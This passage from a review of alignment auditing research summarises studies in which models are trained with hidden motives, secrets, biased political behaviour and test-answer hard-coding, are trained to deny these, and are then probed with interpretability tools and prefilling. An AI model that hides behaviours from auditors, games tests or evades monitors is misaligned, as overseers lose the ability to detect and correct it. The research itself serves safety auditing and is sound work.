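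- A steering vector is a direction that the auditor adds to the activations while the model writes. It is often a difference between two sets of activations, like a mean-difference CAV, but it produces a changed text, whereas a TCAV score counts the signs of slopes.

Other tools turn activations into words. The logit lens treats a middle layer as if it were the last one and lists the words to which the model would then give the highest probability. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural language autoencoder uses two copies of the model, one to describe an activation in words and one to reconstruct the activation from that description.

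None of the audits below tested TCAV scores themselves.

### The same game with AI auditors

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*, Bricken, Wang and colleagues (2025) let an agent chat with a model that had a planted motive, use interpretability tools and search the training data. The agent found the motive in 13% of runs. Single agents tended to fixate on their first ideas, so the researchers ran many in parallel and had another agent combine their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%.

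If the runs were independent, the chance that at least one found the motive would be 43% with four runs and 75% with ten. So either the runs missed the same things or the combining agent sometimes failed to identify a correct finding. Bricken and colleagues also used this game to develop their agent, so the results may be better than they would be on a new model.

They found that interpretability tools and data search were both key to winning. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the agents succeeded with a sparse autoencoder trained on the same data as the model with the planted behaviour, and failed with one trained on data without the invented documents. The first autoencoder may have worked largely as an indirect way to search those documents.

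Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore trained both a sparse autoencoder and a natural language autoencoder on general text. The sparse autoencoder didn't reliably help in any version of the game. It revealed individual preferences, such as the one for chocolate, but not the idea that connected them. Agents using the natural language autoencoder could find the motive without the training data. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (Dubach, 2026) gives their success rate as 12% to 15%, four to five times that of the baselines.

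This is a real gain, but the conditions favoured the natural language autoencoder. It started as a copy of the planted model, so its weights already contained traces of the invented documents. The researchers had also extended the grading rules to give credit for evidence from inside the model. This was reasonable because the old rules undervalued such evidence, but the change also benefits the autoencoder.

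Agents that could search only the text from the first stage often found the invented paper almost immediately, without looking inside the model, and the natural language autoencoder did not help them further. Agents that could also search the data from the second stage did worse, because they expected the fault to be there and mostly searched the wrong data.

### What outputs alone reveal

Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, planted secrets in three families of models. The first had a secret word, the second followed encoded instructions, and the third gave advice that assumed the user was a particular gender. All denied having the secret when asked directly.

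To confirm that the models had learned their secrets, the researchers gave them tasks that require the secret. For example, they asked the first family of models to pick any word and give hints about it, then checked whether the models picked the secret word. The trained models did about as well as ordinary models that had the secret in their prompt.

A smaller language model then acted as the auditor and guessed the secret from a tool's output. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens both made it more successful, but the best methods were based on prefilling, which needs no access to activations. In prefilling, the experimenter writes the beginning of an answer, such as "My secret is:", and the model with the secret continues it. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for and, in the case of gender, had only two options, so its task was closer to confirming a suspicion than to finding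 an unknown fault.

If prefilling can reveal a secret, an auditor who finds it with an interpretability tool may not have needed the tool. Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) designed their experiment in *Pando* around this problem. They trained 720 small models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, from ten pieces of information called fields. Each model had its own planted rule, which used one to four fields, and the researchers kept only models that followed their rule in more than 95% of validation cases. Some models learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation.

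The auditor saw ten of a model's decisions and the output of one tool, wrote down a rule, and used the rule to predict the model's other decisions. The table shows the results for models that had learned no explanation. The F1 score in the last column measures how well the fields in the auditor's rule match those in the real rule. It falls if the auditor misses a field or names a wrong one.

| Added to the ten decisions | Decisions predicted | F1 for fields |
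|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 61.6% |
| Prefilled explanation | 76.4% | 65.7% |
| Gradient for each field | 77.9% | 73.6% |
| Relevance patching, a gradient-based method | 79.7% | 78.4% |
| Sparse autoencoder features chosen by gradient | 74.9% | 63.2% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 62.1% |

Prefilling was the best method when the models had learned truthful explanations, at 81.8%, but it fell to 73.1% when they had learned false ones. That was slightly below the 75.0% auditors reached with the ten decisions alone.

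TCAV differs from a probe in using the gradient, and the gradient helped in this experiment. Zhong and colleagues found that whether a field was part of the rule explained 56% of the variation in relevance patching's scores, but only 2% for the logit lens, whose scores depended mostly on which field was being scored. The method closest to concept sensitivity was choosing sparse autoencoder features by gradient. It brought no gain, and a gradient can't help much if the directions it is combined with don't represent the fields that matter.

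### Fifty-six models and one investigator

For the AuditBench benchmark, Sheshadri and colleagues planted 14 behaviours in separate versions of Llama 3.3 70B. One version flatters the user, and another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions. They planted each behaviour in two ways, using either sample conversations that display it or 40,000 invented documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, also in two ways, for a total of 56 models.

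To confirm that each model had learned its planted behaviour, the researchers tested it in 50 scenarios meant to bring that behaviour out and had another language model score the answers. Every model with a planted behaviour showed it more strongly than the original Llama did.

The auditor was an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It investigated each of the 56 models 16 times with each tool and ended each run with ten guesses. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right.

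| Tool added to ordinary chat | Success |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the second and third rows, the planted model continues a plain text or writes what a user might say, which can reveal things it hides when it answers as an assistant. For each of the three best tools, a second language model wrote up to 100 prompts and ran them all. Without the second model, these tools did no better than ordinary chat.

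The effect of tools that use activations depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour and trained the models to hide it. On the models that were easiest to audit, which had learned the behaviour from documents, five such tools raised auditing success from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, the tools lowered success by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens gave little benefit on any kind of model.

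The tools helped in some cases. For example, one planted model was sceptical of laws to regulate AI. The auditing agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder, 14 with activation oracles, and 15 with each of two tools that used generated prompts.

### Good evidence and failed audits

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the investigator. In one test, a language model that knew the planted behaviour judged whether each of a tool's outputs was strong evidence of that behaviour. In another, a language model saw all the outputs at once and made ten guesses about the behaviour. Tools that did well in these tests often failed to make the investigator more successful, which the researchers call the tool-to-agent gap.

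The first test is easier than an audit. The researchers counted the planted models for which at least 10% of a tool's outputs were strong evidence, so a tool can meet this standard even if nine out of ten outputs are unhelpful. The judge only has to recognise the useful tenth, while an auditor who doesn't know the answer may follow up the others.

Sometimes the agent saw the evidence and still missed the behaviour. One model with a planted behaviour cheated on impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. The sparse autoencoder gave the agent a useful clue, a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, but the agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code.

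Tools can also mislead an agent. Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating those. The agent also never called the simple text-completion tool in two thirds of the runs that offered it, which helps explain why generating the prompts automatically made such a difference.

A stronger auditor might narrow the gap, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. But the experiment with decision rules suggests that the gap can also arise because evidence that is correct and understood still isn't enough for the task. For rules with four fields, relevance patching raised the F1 score by 22.7 percentage points, but the share of decisions predicted rose only from 57.2% to 60.8%. The auditor identified the fields that mattered much more accurately, but still couldn't work out the exact thresholds and how the conditions fitted together.

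### Whether planted behaviours resemble natural ones

An auditor's success in these games may be weak evidence of how well the auditor would do on ordinary models if planting a behaviour leaves traces that a natural one lacks. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, tested how much the method of planting matters. They planted three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food, in models with about a billion parameters, and adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often.

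Activation oracles identified the quirk 41.1% of the time in models trained directly to have it, but only 16.3% of the time in "students" trained on the answers of models that already had it. In another version, the researchers changed part of the model's original training data instead of adding a separate training stage at the end, which is closer to how a quirk might arise during normal development. The quirks in these models were also among the hardest to identify.

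Auditors usually did best when they could compare the planted model with an almost identical one that lacked the quirk, but such a model is often unavailable for a natural behaviour. The quirks and models were simple, so the exact rates may not carry over to large models. Still, even when models show the same quirk equally often, it can be easy or hard to find depending on how it was planted.

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, studied behaviours that nobody had planted. When Google's model Gemma explained a piece of code with the function randomNum(max, min), it gave the wrong range of values in 26 of 30 answers. The names max and min caused the mistake. After the researchers changed them to a and b, Gemma made it in 1 of 30 answers.

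An automated system found thousands of such behaviours in responses to real users' prompts and tested edits that might change them. The researchers then gave another language model a transcript and a proposed edit, and asked whether the edit would change the behaviour. This task is called counterfactual simulation, and as with the edited restaurant reviews, the predictions can be checked against measurements. An edit counted as changing the behaviour if the behaviour's frequency shifted by at least 50 percentage points, and as not changing it if the shift was at most 15 points.

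Some predictors could also use a sparse autoencoder, an activation oracle or a natural language autoencoder. None of these tools improved predictions over the transcript alone, for either of the two models studied or any of the three families of predictor. Karvonen had led the work on activation oracles and two co-authors had led the work on natural language autoencoders, so they had little reason to want the tools to fail.

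The outputs usually mentioned both the feature of the prompt and the behaviour, but the transcript already showed both. The prediction required information about whether the feature caused the behaviour. When an edit did change the behaviour, the natural language autoencoder's output explicitly stated such a connection only 0.6% of the time.

Karvonen and colleagues think this explains why the same kinds of tools had worked on planted behaviours. A secret word stands out because it is active inside the model but appears nowhere in the conversation, whereas the cause of a natural behaviour is often an ordinary part of the prompt. The tasks also differ, because the agent in an auditing game has to come up with the right idea, while these predictors had to judge an idea they were given. A tool could help with the first task without helping with the second.

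The study excluded tools that change the prompt or the activations, because using them would come close to running the experiment whose result the predictor had to guess. Its results are therefore not evidence against steering. The study also didn't test whether gradients would help, as they had with the planted decision rules.

### Practice in late 2026

Developers already use these tools on models they plan to release. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, an early version sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. Descriptions from a natural language autoencoder suggested that the model represented the user as a native Russian speaker. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report that this led them to faulty training data in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the answers in the original language.

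The researchers checked the suggestion against the data, which matters because the descriptions can contain false statements, such as references to a specific source that the text never mentions. They trust general themes more than details, especially when the same claim appears at several neighbouring positions in the text.

The tool's contribution is harder to judge. Karvonen and colleagues examined this case and three others from the same work, and found that Claude Opus could guess each cause from a description of the behaviour alone. In their summary of the study, they add that most such case studies in Anthropic's reports on new models don't show what a reader could have concluded from the transcript. They recommend treating causal claims based on these tools as suggestive only, and testing them with an experiment where possible.

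Auditors also have new methods that don't interpret activations. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) brings out planted behaviours by briefly training a small part of the model on a fixed set of examples. The auditor doesn't need to know what triggers the behaviour, but nobody has compared the method with other auditing methods. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) describes developing internal tools that give AI auditors a large advantage as an open challenge.

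In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk from December 2025, Neel Nanda describes how his team at Google DeepMind turned to more practical work that it can test on today's models. In its reports on new models, Anthropic often uses tools that read activations, typically for questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a model suspected it was being tested without saying so. Karvonen and colleagues still consider the tools valuable for such questions because no other method gives evidence about these internal states, but their own results don't show whether the tools work for this purpose.
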